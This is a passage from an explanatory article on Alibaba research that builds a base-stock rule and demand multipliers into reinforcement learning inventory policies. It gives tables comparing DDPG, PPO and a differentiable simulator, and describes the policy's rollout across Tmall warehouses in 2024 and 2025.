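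The main addition is the base-stock rule from inventory theory. The network outputs a target for total stock, and a formula subtracts the stock already on hand or on order. With a target of 120 units, the order is 30 if 90 units are already in the system, and zero if there are 140. A plain network would have to learn from examples that each extra unit in stock reduces the order by one. In a second addition, the network outputs multipliers for past and forecast demand, so one network can handle products that sell 10 or 10,000 units a week.

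The base-stock rule is optimal in textbook models where customers wait for late deliveries. At Alibaba, a customer who finds a product out of stock counts as a lost sale, so the rule is only approximately right. The error does little harm because the target stock level can depend on the current stock, so the network can learn to cancel the rule's subtraction of current stock from the target where it doesn't help.

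Xie and colleagues tested the rule on simulated products whose demand each day depended on demand the day before. They used two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and DDPG, and a differentiable simulator. DDPG learns to estimate the long-run cost of each order, while the differentiable simulator follows the gradient of the total cost over a whole demand history. The table shows the percentage by which the average cost on new products exceeded that of a near-optimal policy. Each history covers 31 days of demand for one product, and each method had as many histories for tuning as for training.

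| Method | Training histories | Without base-stock rule | With base-stock rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 5 | 15.1 | 8.3 |
| DDPG | 10 | 12.7 | 7.5 |
| PPO | 5 | 16.8 | 10.9 |
| PPO | 10 | 19.4 | 10.7 |
| Differentiable simulator | 5 | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| Differentiable simulator | 10 | 7.1 | 6.6 |

With the rule, DDPG and PPO did better on five histories than on ten without it. This is a rare direct measurement of the data saved by building in known structure, although the structure here is a single subtraction, not an optimiser. The numbers are noisy; PPO without the rule got worse with more data. The simulator gained little from the rule, perhaps because its gradients already pass through the equations for how stock changes.

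The researchers then trained on 50,000 real product histories of 90 days each, with 190 features, and tested on 5,000 histories from several months later. Alibaba measures the share of days on which a product runs out and the turnover time, which is how long an average unit stays in stock. The problem of the wrong objective arises in practice here because the costs per unit of shortage and surplus are hard to determine and nobody observes unmet demand, so Alibaba doesn't train on those costs.

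In training, cutting stockout days by one percentage point counted about as much as cutting turnover time by two days. The last column of the next table combines the two measures using this weighting. All figures are relative to DDPG with both additions, and positive numbers are worse.

| Method | Structure | Stockout days (percentage points) | Turnover time (days) | Combined (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
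| DDPG | None | 10.10 | 6.13 | 26.3 |
| DDPG | Base-stock rule | 6.03 | 6.46 | 18.5 |
| DDPG | Demand multipliers | 4.41 | −0.41 | 8.4 |
| DDPG | Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Differentiable simulator | None | 2.10 | −1.25 | 3.0 |
| Differentiable simulator | Base-stock rule | 2.18 | −2.81 | 1.6 |
| Differentiable simulator | Demand multipliers | 1.74 | 3.80 | 7.3 |
| Differentiable simulator | Both | 1.91 | 0.23 | 4.1 |

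DDPG still needed structure even with 4.5 million product-days of records, though probably not because of a shortage of data. A single DDPG training run took about 24 hours, and each version had only ten attempts at finding good training settings, so the structure may mainly have made training easier. The demand multipliers made the results worse for the simulator.

Alibaba first tried the new policy in July 2024 on 10% of its imported products. Their stockout rate fell by 0.83% and their turnover time by 9.53 days compared with the other 90%. The company had picked products with serious stock problems, so the gains for a typical product would be smaller.

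In April 2025 Alibaba extended the policy to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones, and simulated what the old policies would have done in the same month. Turnover time was one day shorter for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones than in the simulation, with no noticeable change in stockouts. Alibaba estimated that this reduced its 5 billion yuan of stock by 350 million yuan and would save about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs. By October 2025 the policy controlled orders for all of the more than one million product-warehouse combinations Alibaba manages on Tmall.

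The old policies were a mix of earlier reinforcement learning and two-stage predict-and-optimise models. The predict-and-optimise models searched thoroughly for the best order for imported products, but used a quicker, cruder search for the far more numerous domestic products. Xie and colleagues think this partly explains why the new policy gained more on domestic products. Some of its advantage there may therefore have come from replacing a weak optimiser, which a better solver could also have done.
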